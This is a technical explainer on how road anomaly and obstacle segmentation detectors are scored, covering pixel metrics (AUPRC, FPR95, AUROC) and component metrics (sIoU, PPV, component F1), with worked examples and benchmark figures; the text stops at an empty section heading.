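# Pixel-level and object-level metrics for road anomaly segmentation

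## What is scored: score maps, obstacles and two kinds of error

Road anomaly segmentation marks the pixels of a driving image that show an object the vision system never learned to recognise, such as a lost pallet or a deer on the road. It is needed because an ordinary semantic segmentation network assigns every pixel to one class from a list fixed before training. For street scenes, that list is usually the 19 evaluation classes of Cityscapes, a dataset of European city streets, with no class for anything else. In *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019) gave a state-of-the-art network a street image with a tiger in it, and the network labelled the tiger "person" with high confidence.

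*Lost and Found* (Pinggera, Ramos et al., 2016) cites a 2004 figure of 25,000 crashes a year in the United States caused by road debris, and about 150 deaths in 2011 in accidents involving lost hazardous cargo.

Papers use several names for the task, and not consistently. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) uses "anomaly" only for odd instances of a known kind, such as an unusual vehicle, and "out-of-distribution" for wholly unknown kinds. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) uses "anomaly" for any object that fits none of the training classes, so a car in a new colour is not an anomaly. Its benchmark, also called SegmentMeIfYouCan, adds a second task, obstacle segmentation, where the target is anything on the road that a car cannot drive over, whether or not it belongs to a training class.

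### From image to mask

A detector first produces a score map, which gives each pixel a number that is higher where the pixel is more likely to be anomalous. The simplest method reuses the ordinary segmentation network, which outputs a probability at each pixel for every class it knows. The score is one minus the largest of these probabilities, so a pixel whose top class is "road" at 0.98 scores 0.02, and a pixel whose top class is "person" at 0.40 scores 0.60. This method fails when the network is confidently wrong, as with the tiger, because the score is then low. Other detectors learn from stand-in unknown objects, or rebuild the image from the predicted classes and look for places where the copy differs from the original.

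Score maps from different detectors do not share a scale. Some contain probabilities, while others contain distances or negative log-likelihoods that can grow without limit, so a score of 0.6 from one detector is not comparable to 0.6 from another. Evaluation therefore depends on how a detector ranks the pixels and on the threshold applied to that ranking.

A score threshold, δ, turns the score map into a yes-or-no map, called the mask, in which every pixel with a score above δ counts as anomalous. A low δ gives a mask that covers more of each obstacle and usually more clean road as well. Some pixel metrics, such as the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), are computed over all values of δ and so use the whole score map. Counting objects requires a single mask.

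Chan and colleagues represent objects as connected components, which are groups of anomalous pixels joined through their neighbours. They count all eight pixels around a pixel as its neighbours, so two anomalous pixels that touch only at a corner belong to the same component. The true components come from the human labels and the predicted ones from the mask. A component does not always match one object. Two boxes whose labels touch form one true component, and a cow behind a signpost can be split into two. Chan and colleagues accept this because, they argue, a self-driving car needs to know where the anomalous regions are more than how many objects they contain.

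Pixels that annotators label "void" are left out of the scoring, so marking one neither helps nor hurts the detector. In RoadAnomaly21, the benchmark's set for the anomaly task, this label covers things like mountains, water and street lights, plus ambiguous cases. In RoadObstacle21, its set for the obstacle task, the label covers everything outside the road, so false alarms on buildings, for example, don't affect the score. Shoeb and colleagues point out that in practice the road area often comes from a separate network, which reduces the task to telling foreground from background. *DriveOSS* (2026), a dataset for anomaly segmentation in three dimensions, still leaves bus shelters, benches and other fixtures away from the road out of its scores, along with unlabelled points.

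### Precision and recall, for pixels and for objects

Two questions recur in every metric. Recall is the share of what is truly there that the detector found. Precision is the share of what the detector reported that is truly there. With TP for true positives, FP for false positives and FN for false negatives:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

The formulas stay the same for pixels and objects; the things one counts change.

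| | Counting pixels | Counting objects |
|---|---|---|
| True positive | an anomalous pixel inside the mask | a true component that the mask covers well enough |
| False negative | an anomalous pixel outside the mask | a true component that the mask covers too little, or not at all |
| False positive | a normal pixel inside the mask | a predicted component with too few anomalous pixels in it |
| True negative | a normal pixel outside the mask | no equivalent |

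Defining "well enough" and "too few" requires an overlap threshold τ and a rule for measuring overlap. Pixel-level scoring needs no such rule, because each pixel is either inside the mask or outside it.

The object column of the table has an empty cell because nobody can count the obstacles that are absent from a clear road. Objects therefore have no false positive rate, and no counterpart to the metrics that depend on one. The object counts also mix two kinds of component, because true positives and false negatives are true components, while false positives are predicted components. If a detector covers most of one dog with three separate patches, all of them on the dog, that gives one true positive and no false positives, although the mask holds three components. A single patch over two neighbouring crates can likewise count as two true positives. TP + FP therefore need not equal the number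 of components in the mask, and object precision is a slightly looser notion than pixel precision.

One can compute a pixel-level score for each image and average the results, or pool the pixels of all test images and compute a single score. Shoeb and colleagues pool the pixels, as does SegmentMeIfYouCan. Pooling keeps a few odd images from having too much influence on the result, but an image filled by an elephant then contributes far more anomalous pixels than one with a brick in the distance.

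### The test sets

How far pixel counts and object counts drift apart depends on the sizes of the things in the test set. Chan and colleagues give these figures for the three sets that matter most:

| Test set | Images | True components | Anomalous pixels | Normal pixels | Component size in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | 100 | 262 | 13.83% | 82.17% | 122 to 883,319 |
| RoadObstacle21 | 327 | 388 | 0.12% | 39.08% | 18 to 77,435 |
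| LostAndFound-NoKnown | 1,043 | 1,709 | 0.12% | 15.31% | about as in RoadObstacle21 |

The percentages are shares of all image pixels, and the remaining pixels are not scored. Among scored pixels alone, about 14% are anomalous in RoadAnomaly21, 0.8% in LostAndFound-NoKnown and 0.3% in RoadObstacle21. A detector that marked every pixel as anomalous would have these values as its pixel precision, which is one reason why pixel scores cannot be compared across datasets.

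RoadAnomaly21 consists of web photographs from around the world, each of a different scene, with the anomaly anywhere in the picture. Animals appear in 66 of the 100 images, and the largest component fills more than a third of its image. The components total 259 in the paper's breakdown by size and 262 elsewhere in the paper. RoadObstacle21 is closer to what a car would meet. Its photographs show objects such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps placed on roads in Switzerland and Germany, at various distances and on gravel, on wet asphalt, in snow and at night. The average obstacle covers 0.10% of the image, or roughly 2,000 pixels at the 1920×1080 resolution listed in *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets.

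LostAndFound-NoKnown comes from the dataset of Pinggera and colleagues, who drove past small objects on German streets with a stereo camera and labelled every tenth frame. Chan and colleagues removed the images with children or bicycles as obstacles, which networks trained on Cityscapes are already trained to recognise. The remaining images contain 1,709 components, but this count overstates their variety. There are only seven kinds of object, compared with 31 in RoadObstacle21, and consecutive frames can be nearly identical. One sequence supplies 18 test images.

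Results tables often also include Fishyscapes, a benchmark by Blum and colleagues. Its main parts are a relabelled selection from Lost and Found and a set of Cityscapes images with foreign objects pasted in. Shoeb and colleagues leave the pasted images out of their survey because many detectors train on pasted objects and may learn to spot the pasting. They also leave out RoadAnomaly, the collection that RoadAnomaly21 extends, because its camera positions are very different from those on a normal car.

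None of these datasets is large enough to represent everything that can fall on a road, and Chan and colleagues warn against treating their benchmark as a safety guarantee.

### What a pixel count can hide

Two errors matter for the vehicle. A missed obstacle is a real object that the detector does not mark, and the car may drive into it. A false obstacle, which some papers call a hallucinated obstacle, is a predicted object where there is none, and the car may brake for it. Both occur in traffic. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) lists Waymo cars that failed to detect chains and poles, and phantom braking with Tesla's camera-based driver assistance. In its own simulations, missed detection was among the faults with the highest odds ratios.

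False obstacles cause harm less directly. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports that phantom obstacles triggered emergency braking 41.8% of the time in simulated highway runs. In 38.7% of the affected runs, the headway fell below 1.2 seconds right after the braking, which raises the risk of a rear-end collision. Most of the phantoms lasted less than 0.3 seconds. They came from attacks on a laser scanner, so the percentages do not carry over to a camera network, but the controller would probably react the same way, at least where the planner has no second sensor to check against.

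A pixel count weights each object by its area in the image, which shrinks with distance. A pallet far ahead may cover only a few hundred pixels while the car still has room to stop. In 2016, Pinggera and colleagues called the bias toward objects with large image areas the main drawback of their pixel-level curve and added an object-level metric. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) gives the same reason for reporting both kinds of metric.

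The largest obstacle in RoadObstacle21 has about 4,300 times as many pixels as the smallest (see the table of test sets). Missing the smallest one, which has 18 pixels, lowers pixel recall exactly as much as trimming 18 pixels from the edge of the largest, where two careful annotators might well disagree by more. Likewise, pixel precision is the same whether sixty wrongly marked pixels form a harmless thin fringe around a crate that the detector has found or a clump on empty road, which is a false obstacle.

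Counting objects instead weights every component equally, however small or harmless, which is also a choice. Pinggera and colleagues left objects lower than 5 cm out of their results because they considered such objects harmless. Neither pixel counts nor component counts measure how hazardous an object is.

### Three detectors on one road

An invented example shows the difference. An image has a scored road area of 1,000,000 pixels, with two obstacles on the road. Obstacle A, a mattress near the car, covers 9,900 pixels, and obstacle B, a brick far ahead, covers 100. The other 990,000 pixels are clear road. Three detectors, each with its own score threshold, produce the following masks.

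| | Pixels marked on A | Pixels marked on B | Marks on clear road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector 1 | 9,900 | 0 | none |
| Detector 2 | 9,410 | 90 | ten spots of 60 pixels each |
| Detector 3 | 9,900 | 100 | one spot of 2,000 pixels |

The marked part of each obstacle forms a single piece, and the false spots touch neither the obstacles nor each other. This case is less extreme than RoadObstacle21 because anomalous pixels make up 1% of the scored area, compared with 0.3% in RoadObstacle21, and one obstacle is only 99 times the size of the other.

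Detector 1 has 100 pixels wrong, Detector 2 has 1,100 and Detector 3 has 2,000. Detector 1 is by far the best by this count, but it is the only one that would let the car hit the brick. Detector 2 finds both obstacles, with slightly ragged outlines, but also reports ten that do not exist. Detector 3 outlines both obstacles perfectly but reports one false obstacle twenty times the size of the brick.

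## Computing the pixel-level metrics: AUPRC, FPR95 and AUROC

The simplest pixel score needs only the three masks from the invented example. Pixel F1 is the harmonic mean of pixel precision and pixel recall, which in terms of counts comes to

pixel F1 = 2 · TP / (2 · TP + FP + FN)

| | TP | FP | FN | Pixel precision | Pixel recall | Pixel F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector 1 | 9,900 | 0 | 100 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.995 |
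| Detector 2 | 9,500 | 600 | 500 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.945 |
| Detector 3 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 0.833 | 1.000 | 0.909 |

The order simply follows the number of wrong pixels. Overlooking the brick costs Detector 1 half a percentage point.

Pixel F1 is computed from a single mask, obtained at one score threshold δ, so a good detector gets a low F1 if δ is badly chosen. AUPRC, FPR95 and AUROC are computed from the score map by varying δ over all its values.

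### From score maps to curves

To compute any of the three metrics, the evaluator first drops the ignored pixels, puts the remaining pixels of all test images into one list and sorts it by score, highest first. Lowering δ adds pixels to the mask in this order, and pixels with equal scores enter together because no threshold can separate them. For RoadObstacle21, at 1920×1080 pixels per image, the list has roughly 266 million entries, of which about 0.8 million are anomalous.

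At each δ the evaluator computes pixel precision and pixel recall for the resulting mask, and with them the false positive rate:

FPR(δ) = normal pixels scoring above δ / all normal pixels

Recall is also called the true positive rate. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, and AUPRC is the area under it. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false positive rate, and AUROC is the area under it. FPR95 is the false positive rate at one point on the ROC curve, where the threshold δ is the highest that still gives a recall of at least 95%. Results tables usually report AUPRC and FPR95 as percentages.

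Suppose a detector ranks ten pixels, four anomalous (A) and six normal (N), in the order A A N A N N A N N N. This example is small enough to compute all three metrics by hand.

| After passing the | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| first A | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0 |
| second A | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| third A | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| fourth A | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

Recall rises by 0.25 at each anomalous pixel, so AUPRC is 0.25 × (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.57) = 0.83. AUROC is equal to the probability that a randomly drawn anomalous pixel scores higher than a randomly drawn normal one, with ties counting half. Here 20 of the 24 pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is also 0.83, though the match with AUPRC is a coincidence. FPR95 is 0.50, because a recall of 95% requires all four anomalous pixels, and three of the six normal pixels rank above the lowest-ranked of these.

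Chan and colleagues write AUPRC as an integral of precision over recall, without specifying how to approximate it. The sum above treats the curve as a staircase, and this sum is what "average precision" strictly means. Joining the points with straight lines gives a different area, and the gap can be large if many pixels share a score. Suppose a detector ranks 90% of RoadObstacle21's anomalous pixels above all clean road and gives every other pixel a score of zero. The staircase gives an AUPRC of 0.90. Straight lines give 0.95, because they include intermediate precision values that no threshold achieves. Anyone who compares their own AUPRC with a published one should check which rule each used.

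### One threshold for all images

Pooling and per-image averaging differ in how much weight large objects get and in whether scores must be comparable across images.

Suppose a day image and a night image each have 10 anomalous and 990 normal pixels. The detector gives the road a score of 0.1 by day and 0.5 by night, and the obstacle 0.4 by day and 0.9 by night. Within each image the ranking is perfect, so averaging per image gives an AUPRC of 1, an AUROC of 1 and an FPR95 of 0. When the pixels are pooled, the night road ranks above the daytime obstacle, so AUPRC falls to 0.51, AUROC falls to 0.75 and FPR95 rises to 50%.

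The pooled metrics better reflect how a car with a fixed δ would perform, since any fixed δ that marks both obstacles here also marks the whole night road. Such shifts in score are realistic. Chan and colleagues found that no method performed consistently across the different scenes in RoadObstacle21, and they note that a gravel or wet surface may differ enough from the training images to be mistaken for an anomaly. Per-image averaging would hide much of the effect of such a shift, provided the scores rise evenly over the whole image.

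Averaging over images also has to skip any image without an obstacle, because recall is undefined for it. False obstacles in that image are then not counted. Pooling includes all of the image's pixels as normal pixels.

### What rare anomalies do to the numbers

The ten-pixel example has four anomalous pixels and six normal ones, a far milder imbalance than on a real road. If we replace each normal pixel with 100 that have nearly the same score, the ROC curve doesn't change, so AUROC stays at 0.83 and FPR95 at 0.50. But precision falls, because the third and fourth anomalous pixels now have 100 and 300 normal pixels ranked above them instead of one and three. AUPRC drops from 0.83 to 0.51, although the detector is no worse at telling the two kinds of pixel apart.

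The same arithmetic on RoadObstacle21 shows that a good ROC point can come with low precision. A detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate marks 0.114% of all image pixels correctly (95% of the 0.12% that are anomalous) and 0.391% wrongly (1% of the 39.08% that are normal). Its precision is 0.114 / 0.505, or about 23%, so more than three-quarters of the marked pixels are clean road. On a 1920×1080 image, the wrongly marked area averages about 8,100 pixels, roughly four times the size of an average obstacle in the set.

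The table repeats the calculation for three test sets, each time at 95% recall.

| False positive rate | Precision on RoadAnomaly21 | Precision on LostAndFound-NoKnown | Precision on RoadObstacle21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62% | 7% | 3% |
| 1% | 94% | 43% | 23% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 88% | 74% |

An FPR95 of 10 is a tolerable result on the first set and useless on the third.

Imbalance also determines the AUPRC of a random detector. A detector that assigns scores at random marks the same share of anomalous and normal pixels at every δ, so its precision equals the share of anomalous pixels in the scored area. Its expected AUPRC is therefore about 14% on RoadAnomaly21 and 0.3% on RoadObstacle21. Its expected FPR95 is 95% and its expected AUROC is 0.5 on any test set.

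An AUPRC is only meaningful when compared with this random level. In the results of Chan and colleagues, the maximum softmax method (one minus the network's highest class probability) has an AUPRC of 28.0 on RoadAnomaly21 and 15.7 on RoadObstacle21. The first value is higher but only twice the random level, while the second is about 50 times the random level. *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (Varghese, Hueger and Maag, 2026) reports results for a detector that looks for holes in the predicted road surface. Its AUPRC is 51.3 on RoadObstacle21 but 14.6 on RoadAnomaly21, which is practically the random level. The paper attributes the weak result to the many anomalies in RoadAnomaly21 that are on sidewalks, in vegetation or in the sky, where the method is not meant to find anything.

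Dividing each AUPRC by its floor doesn't make scores comparable across test sets either, because a perfect detector reaches 7 times the floor on RoadAnomaly21 and more than 300 times the floor on RoadObstacle21. AUPRC can rank detectors on one test set, but AUPRC alone isn't enough to compare results across test sets.

### AUPRC or AUROC

The usual argument for AUPRC is based on this imbalance. Shoeb and colleagues prefer it because AUROC depends heavily on the large number of normal pixels, and Chan and colleagues make it their main pixel metric because it emphasises the rare class. For Fishyscapes, Blum and colleagues rank detectors by average precision because anomalous pixels are rare, and add FPR95 as a second metric because false alarms at high recall matter for safety.

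Both areas are averages over the anomalous pixels, which makes the difference between them easy to state. Let π be the share of anomalous pixels among the scored ones. For each anomalous pixel, set δ at its score, and let F be the false positive rate there and M the share of all scored pixels in the mask. Then

1 − AUROC = average of F

1 − AUPRC = (1 − π) × average of F / M

AUROC counts a false positive the same wherever it occurs in the ranking. AUPRC divides by the size of the mask, so a false positive lowers it more near the top of the ranking, where the mask is still small. In the ten-pixel ranking, swapping the third and fourth pixels (N A becomes A N) raises AUROC by 0.042 and AUPRC by 0.063. The same swap at the sixth and seventh pixels also raises AUROC by 0.042, but raises AUPRC by only 0.024.

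However, imbalance alone doesn't make AUROC wrong. Its insensitivity to π is even useful, because π in a test set depends largely on how people built the set. Every image in RoadObstacle21 was taken to show an obstacle. If 99 of 100 images showed a clear road instead, the detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate would have a pixel precision of 0.3% rather than 23%. The published AUPRC is therefore a poor guide to precision on an ordinary drive. AUPRC also gives the most weight to improvements among the highest-scoring anomalous pixels, which are the easy ones. A safety engineer may care more about the hard, low-scoring ones, where small obstacles tend to be.

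The objection is right about the reason, but that does not make AUROC a good metric for road obstacles. With more than 300 normal pixels for every anomalous one, a car can only use thresholds at the far left edge of the ROC curve. At a false positive rate of 1%, three-quarters of the mask is already clean road. AUROC averages the true positive rate over all false positive rates, and 99% of that range lies above this point. Even at an AUROC of 0.99, an average of 1% of the normal pixels score higher than an anomalous pixel, which on RoadObstacle21 is over three times the total number of obstacle pixels.

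SegmentMeIfYouCan does not report AUROC, but one can estimate it roughly from FPR95 by assuming that the scores of anomalous and normal pixels follow bell curves of the same width. The table gives this estimate for four detectors, alongside the AUPRC and FPR95 that Shoeb and colleagues list for RoadObstacle21. RbA scores a pixel by how firmly all known classes reject it. Maximized Entropy retrains the network to be uncertain about stand-in unknown objects. SynBoost compares the image with a rebuilt copy.

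| Detector | AUPRC | FPR95 | Precision at 95% recall | AUROC (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | 95.12 | 0.08 | 78% | 0.9997 |
| Maximized Entropy | 85.07 | 0.75 | 28% | 0.998 |
| SynBoost | 71.34 | 3.15 | 8% | 0.993 |
| Maximum softmax | 15.72 | 16.60 | 2% | 0.968 |

The last column is only a rough estimate because real scores do not follow bell curves, but it shows why AUROC values near 99% are hard to interpret. Three detectors whose precision at 95% recall ranges from 8% to 78% differ by less than 0.007 in estimated AUROC. 1 − AUROC differs by a factor of about 20 between SynBoost and RbA, but rounding AUROC to two decimals hides most of this difference. When a paper reports only AUROC, comparing the values of 1 − AUROC is more informative.

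AUPRC and AUROC can also rank detectors in opposite orders. One can treat the masks of the three invented detectors as score maps that are one at marked pixels and zero elsewhere.

| | AUPRC | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector 1 | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0% |
| Detector 2 | 0.894 | 0.975 | 0.06% |
| Detector 3 | 0.833 | 0.999 | 0.20% |

Detector 3 has the lowest AUPRC of the three detectors but the highest AUROC. Its 2,000 false pixels are only 0.2% of the clean road, whereas the 100 pixels that Detector 1 misses are 1% of the anomalous pixels, and AUROC weights these two percentages equally. Whether a false obstacle of 2,000 pixels is a less serious error than a missed brick depends on the car and the traffic behind it, which neither metric measures.

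### What FPR95 adds

AUPRC averages precision over the whole range of recall, so a detector can have a high AUPRC if its precision is excellent up to 80% recall and terrible beyond that. FPR95 measures the false positive rate at 95% recall, and Shoeb and colleagues call it the more safety-relevant of the two. In their survey, RbA and UEM, a separate detection module on top of an unchanged segmentation network, have similar AUPRC values on LostAndFound-NoKnown (79.25 and 81.04), but their FPR95 values are 22.57 and 1.45. To find 95% of the anomalous pixels, RbA has to mark more than a fifth of the normal road pixels as anomalous.

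The opposite weakness is that FPR95 ignores the top of the ranking. Varghese and colleagues tested several ways of prompting SAM 2, a general-purpose segmentation model, to outline the road, and counted everything else as anomalous. On Lost and Found, a prompt of three points on the road and two points above it gave an AUPRC of 24.46 and an FPR95 of 4.88. Adding a box around the lower 70% of the image nearly tripled AUPRC, to 71.13, but lowered FPR95 only to 3.20, so the two prompts look nearly equal on FPR95 alone.

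The two metrics can also rank detectors differently. *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presents PEBAL, which gives the network an extra output class for anomalous pixels. On RoadObstacle21, the survey reports a better FPR95 for PEBAL than for maximum softmax (12.68 against 16.60) but a much worse AUPRC (4.98 against 15.72). PEBAL therefore ranks much more clean road above the obstacles that both methods can find. Its better FPR95 is of no practical use, because at an FPR95 of 12.68 only about 2% of the marked pixels are anomalous.

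### How FPR95 collapses

FPR95 can jump sharply when the share of anomalous pixels that a detector misses passes 5%. Suppose a detector gives slightly more than 5% of the anomalous pixels its lowest score, which it also gives to most of the clean road. Any threshold above that score leaves recall below 95%, so reaching 95% requires a threshold that marks every pixel as anomalous. FPR95 is then 100%, however well the detector ranks the remaining pixels.

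Detector 2 marks 9,500 of 10,000 anomalous pixels, so its recall is exactly 95% and its FPR95 is 0.06%. If it marked one fewer pixel on the mattress, its recall would fall to 94.99% and its FPR95 would rise to 100%, while its AUPRC would change by about 0.0001.

A real example is LR (likelihood ratio), which the survey by Shoeb and colleagues lists with an AUPRC of 83.70 and an FPR95 of 100.00 on LostAndFound-NoKnown. The survey cites Shoeb, Nayal and colleagues (2024), *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios*, for this method. LR prompts the Segment Anything Model (SAM) with a regular grid of points to cut the image into segments. It then compares each segment with 10,000 stored examples of free road and 10,000 of obstacles, and labels it according to which set it resembles more.

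An obstacle can only get a high score if SAM gives it a segment of its own, and small objects may lie between the grid points. Shoeb, Nayal and colleagues confirm that this breaks FPR95, because over 5% of the obstacles do not become separate segments and count as free space by default. FPR95 counts pixels, so the missed obstacles must also contain over 5% of the anomalous pixels. If they computed AUPRC with the staircase sum, their result of 83.70 means that the share of anomalous pixels at the lowest score cannot be much more than 16%.

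Their own table has a dash where the survey has 100.00, and both entries can be defended because the literature has two formulas for FPR95. Chan and colleagues define it at the threshold where recall equals 0.95, and LR has no such threshold because its recall jumps from below 95% to 100%. The survey takes the smallest false positive rate with a recall of at least 0.95, which always exists and is 100% here. On RoadObstacle21, LR has an FPR95 of 0.20 and an AUPRC of 92.00. It presumably skips small objects on both sets, but on RoadObstacle21 the skipped pixels make up no more than 5% of the obstacle pixels.

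The second example is road inpainting, a method that repaints patches of road and scores how much the original image differs from the repainted one. On the small validation set of RoadObstacle21, Chan and colleagues report an AUPRC of 90.4 and an FPR95 of 98.9 for it. Of the eleven methods compared, road inpainting has the highest pixel F1 at its best threshold (89.0) and the worst FPR95.

An FPR95 of 98.9 means that at least one anomalous pixel in twenty scored no higher than nearly all of the clean road. The cause can't be determined from the numbers alone, but an obstacle that the repainted image reproduced almost unchanged would have this effect. With only 45 obstacles in 30 images, one or two large ones could contain the necessary 5% of anomalous pixels. Since the value is 98.9 and not 100, the low-scoring pixels were probably near the bottom of the ranking and not all tied at one lowest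 score, so this case is similar to the LR case. Road inpainting also has difficulty with the last few percent of anomalous pixels beyond the small set. Its FPR95 is 47.1 on the full test set, where its AUPRC is 52.6, and 35.7 on LostAndFound-NoKnown, where its AUPRC is 83.0.

An FPR95 close to 100 can also come from a detector that is bad throughout. In the same validation table, an ensemble of segmentation networks has an FPR95 of 98.3 and an AUPRC of 4.7. Varghese and colleagues report an FPR95 of 100.00 and an AUPRC of 7.05 for a single-point prompt on SOS, a set of street obstacle videos. In *Multi-Scale Foreground-Background Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, Marschall and Maag (2024) report an FPR95 of 100 in every setting they tried for CutLER, a model that proposes object masks without labelled training data, with AUPRC between 18.1 and 22.5. Like LR, CutLER outputs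 masks for whole objects, so pixels outside every mask probably get the same minimum score.

For this reason, FPR95 should be reported with AUPRC. An FPR95 near 100 together with a high AUPRC means that the detector misses a small part of the anomalous pixels. The recall it reaches just before the predicted mask spreads over most of the image is then also useful. Summary columns sometimes average such an FPR95 with values from other test sets, but the mean does not describe performance on any of them.

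## Computing the component-level metrics: sIoU, PPV and component F1

Unlike the pixel-level metrics AUPRC, FPR95 and AUROC, the component-level metrics depend on which pixels are adjacent, because they group pixels into obstacles before counting anything. Shuffling the pixels of every test image, while keeping each score with its label, would leave the pixel-level metrics unchanged. The component-level metrics need a mask, and the steps below apply to any mask, whatever score threshold or size filter produced it.

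Chan and colleagues defined the three metrics for SegmentMeIfYouCan. Later benchmarks took them over, among them the anomaly benchmark in *Open-World Panoptic Segmentation* (2024).

### From a mask to one number

The evaluator first finds the connected components of the labels and those of the mask, image by image. Each true component k then gets a segment-wise intersection over union:

sIoU(k) = |k ∩ P(k)| / |(k ∪ P(k)) \ A(k)|

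The bars mean "number of pixels in". P(k) is the union of all predicted components that share at least one pixel with k, each taken whole. A(k) contains the pixels of all the other true components, and the backslash removes them from the union. Since k and A(k) never overlap, the formula simplifies to

sIoU(k) = marked pixels of k / (all pixels of k + normal pixels in P(k))

An obstacle's sIoU therefore falls when the mask misses some of its pixels or when the predictions that touch it include clean road. If no prediction touches the obstacle, its sIoU is 0.

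Each predicted component p gets a positive predictive value:

PPV(p) = |p ∩ T(p)| / |p|

T(p) is the union of the true components that p touches, so PPV is the pixel precision within one predicted component. A predicted component entirely on clean road has a PPV of 0.

The overlap threshold τ turns both values into counts. A true component counts as found (TP) if its sIoU is above τ and as missed (FN) otherwise. A predicted component counts as false (FP) if its PPV is at or below τ. If its PPV is above τ, it does not enter the counts at all. With the counts summed over all test images,

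F1(τ) = 2 · TP(τ) / (2 · TP(τ) + FN(τ) + FP(τ))

Any single τ would be arbitrary, so the benchmark computes component F1 by averaging F1(τ) over eleven values of τ (0.25, 0.30 and so on up to 0.75).

The table shows three of the eleven steps for Maximized Entropy on RoadObstacle21, which has 388 true components. Chan and colleagues list the missed and false components, and the number found is 388 minus the number missed.

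| τ | Found | Missed | False | F1(τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 252 | 136 | 151 | 63.7% |
| 0.50 | 211 | 177 | 158 | 55.7% |
| 0.75 | 141 | 247 | 174 | 40.1% |

The average over all eleven values is 54.2%. Raising τ from 0.25 to 0.75 makes the detector miss 111 more obstacles but adds only 23 false components. If its masks mostly spilled over the edges of obstacles, many more predicted components would have dropped to a PPV of 0.75 or less, so the detector probably marked only part of most of the 111. The 151 components that are false even at the lowest τ are a different kind of error, because at least three-quarters of their pixels are clean road.

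Every component has the same weight in these counts, but the same outline error lowers the sIoU more for a small component than for a large one. If the mask of a 10 by 10 pixel brick is one pixel too wide on every side, it has 144 pixels. The sIoU is then 100/144, or 0.69, and the brick counts as missed at τ = 0.70 and 0.75. The same error on a mattress of 100 by 99 pixels gives an sIoU of 0.96, which is above every τ.

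The score depends on whether the mask is too large or too small. The brick's oversized mask also has a PPV of 0.69, so at the two highest values of τ it results in both a missed obstacle and a false detection. A mask one pixel too narrow on every side has an sIoU of 0.64, so the obstacle counts as missed at three values of τ. Its PPV is 1, however, so it never counts as a false detection.

### Where sIoU comes from

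The idea is older than the benchmark and originally had a different purpose. In *Prediction Error Meta Classification in Semantic Segmentation*, Rottmann, Colling and colleagues (2018) wanted to use a network's own uncertainty to predict whether a segment in its output overlaps any true region of the same class. On the Cityscapes validation images, 11,331 of the 45,194 segments that the stronger of their two networks produced had no such overlap.

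They also wanted to predict how good the overlap was, but ordinary intersection over union (IoU) was a poor target for this. IoU divides the number of pixels two regions share by the number in either region. In one of their images, the prediction for a traffic light cut a region of vegetation in two. The small piece on one side of the light was correct, but its IoU was very low because it was compared with the whole region. Their adjusted IoU excludes from the union any true pixels that other predicted segments already cover. It is never lower than ordinary IoU, and both are zero for the same segments. It was also slightly easier to predict, with about two percentage points more of the variance explained.

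Rottmann and colleagues computed this value for each predicted segment. Chan and colleagues compute it for each true component, using the same formula with truth and prediction exchanged. The exchange also swaps the cases that the two parts of the formula handle. In the 2018 version, the subtraction handles a true region that the prediction breaks into pieces. In the benchmark, P(k) collects such pieces, and subtracting A(k) handles a prediction that extends over several obstacles.

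Scoring only the true components would leave out false obstacles, because a patch predicted on empty road touches no true component. The benchmark therefore uses PPV to score the predicted components. Rottmann and colleagues had considered the same quantity, which they called "intersection over segment size", and advised against using it as the only performance measure, since a segment can have the perfect value of 1 without matching the true region. For example, a mask with a single pixel on the largest obstacle in the test set has a mean PPV of 1.

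The results of Chan and colleagues on LostAndFound-NoKnown support the warning. Maximum softmax and Maximized Entropy have similar mean PPVs there, 62.2 and 63.1, but at τ = 0.50 maximum softmax misses 1,575 of the 1,709 obstacles and Maximized Entropy misses 781. Mean sIoU has the opposite problem, since it does not account for false components. On RoadObstacle21, embedding density, which scores how unusual a network's internal features are, has a mean sIoU of 35.6, against 19.7 for maximum softmax. However, its masks contain about 11,000 false components in 327 images, and its component F1 is 2.4.

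### One prediction over several obstacles

Chan and colleagues illustrate the effect of A(k) with a drawing of two cases. In the first, a predicted rectangle covers one target and an equal area of background, and both IoU and sIoU are 0.50. In the second, the same rectangle covers two targets side by side. For each target, IoU is still 0.50 because half of the rectangle lies on the other one, but sIoU is 0.99. sIoU cannot reach 1 here because separate targets are always at least one pixel apart and the rectangle also covers the gap.

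Their example from a real image is less tidy. One predicted component runs over two obstacles of different size:

| | IoU | sIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Larger obstacle | 68.18% | 87.01% |
| Smaller obstacle | 21.68% | 68.44% |

The four percentages show that the patch covers about three times as many pixels of the larger obstacle as of the smaller one, and that at least 90% of the patch lies on one or the other. The smaller obstacle has a low IoU almost entirely because the patch also correctly covers the larger one.

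If this patch and these two obstacles were the whole test set, component F1 averaged over τ would be 0.94 with sIoU and 0.55 with ordinary IoU in the same formulas. With sIoU, both obstacles count as found up to τ = 0.65, and only the larger one does at 0.70 and 0.75. With ordinary IoU, the smaller obstacle would count as missed at every τ and the larger one at 0.70 and 0.75.

sIoU never exceeds the fraction of an obstacle's pixels that the mask covers, so merging cannot make an obstacle count as found if the mask does not cover it.

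### One obstacle in several pieces

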